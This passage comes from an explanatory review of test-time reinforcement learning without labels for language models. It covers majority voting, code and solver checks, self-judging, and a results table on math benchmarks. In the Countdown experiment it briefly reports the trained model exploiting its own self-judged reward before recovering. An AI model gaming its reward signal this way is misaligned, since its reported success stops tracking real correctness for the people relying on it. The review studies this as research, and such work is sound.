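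Two of the models got almost the full gain by checking their own work. The mathematics model gained less than a point that way, perhaps because it is worse at writing code. The coding model is very unlikely to have supplied the answers, since it solves only 1.7% of AIME problems itself.

AIME accuracy was also higher when the coding model could run programs to judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's samples (20.8%) than when it only read them (18.3%). Letting the model being trained run programs while solving the problems gave worse results than TTRL. Liao and colleagues attribute this to coding errors mixing with reasoning errors.

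The clearest result comes from logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The checking model translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver called Z3 tested them. For these puzzles, the solver can test whether a solution satisfies the whole puzzle. A small Qwen model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL.

In mathematics, the program is a weaker check because it follows the sample's own reasoning. If a sample misreads "radius" as "diameter", the program may repeat the mistake and confirm the wrong answer. The program catches arithmetic errors more reliably than misunderstandings. The checking model judged only 73% to 75% of samples correctly, which is why giving confirmed samples extra votes worked better than discarding the others. With a very weak checking model, the labels became less stable than under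 ordinary majority voting.

### When the model judges its own answers

Self-reflection needs no outside tool. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the model chooses among summaries of its own solutions, one for each distinct answer, and the chosen answer replaces the majority answer. According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), the model being trained both writes the summaries and chooses among them.

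This choice doesn't directly depend on the number of votes. In the 4-3-1 vote, A, B and C each appear once in the comparison, so even C can become the label. This gives correct minority answers a better chance, which may explain the method's 9.1-point lead over TTRL on AIME 2024. But the model that made the mistakes is also the judge, so it may favor an answer based on the same misconception.

He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression that makes 10 from 2, 3 and 4 takes some search, but checking that 2 × 3 + 4 works takes one line of arithmetic. A target can also have several valid expressions, which would split the majority vote. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses questions like these, where training has to preserve different solutions as well as check whether they are correct.

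Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model judged whether its own solutions were correct, and its judgements served as the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than when rewarded for low entropy. Reward accuracy fell until around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own judgements. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the fraction of truly correct solutions kept rising.

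The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. He and colleagues tried two wordings of the checking prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The experiment did not include a majority reward, so it can't show that self-checking beats TTRL. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because a few lines of code can check any solution perfectly. A more useful test would use a task where checking is easier than solving but no program can check solutions exactly.

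### What a vote cannot reveal

Three of the methods have results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| TTRL with fixed advantages | 20.6 | – | 75.0 |
| T3RL | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |
| SCOPE | 22.5 | 51.2 | 76.9 |
| DDRL without final fine-tuning | 20.2 | 46.3 | 74.6 |
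| DDRL | 25.0 | 52.9 | 80.7 |

T3RL is the only one of these methods that uses outside evidence, but it does not have the best scores. Using advantages of a fixed size improves scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 by about as much. Small differences between the rows mean little, since the papers used different settings, and the DDRL and T3RL papers took their TTRL scores from Zuo and colleagues instead of rerunning TTRL. Still, the table shows that changing how the model learns from its labels can add several points, even without a new way to find out which labels are right.

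Reweighting the votes can't show whether A or B is right, because a 4-3-1 vote looks the same either way. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue more generally that, without external supervision, a method usually can't detect when the model's most likely answer is wrong. RESTRAIN and DDRL can still help by making doubtful updates smaller, which gives the model more time to learn from other questions.

Confidence and self-reflection use more than the vote counts, but they come from the same model and can share its errors. Training the model to check answers does not remove this dependence if the training examples come from votes. *TRUER* (2026) raises this objection to CoVerRL and TTRL-CoCoV. TTRL-CoCoV uses one-sided votes to train the model to check answers, then uses those checks to choose labels for problems with split votes. If a misconception wins a one-sided vote, the checker would be trained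 on it as a correct answer.

An outside check can show whether A or B is right, but only if the task allows one. Code can confirm a calculation and a solver can test a logic puzzle, but neither can determine whether an essay interprets a poem well or whether a physics problem has been set up correctly. Where a program can check every answer exactly, as in Countdown, the result can serve as the reward, so training doesn't need a vote.
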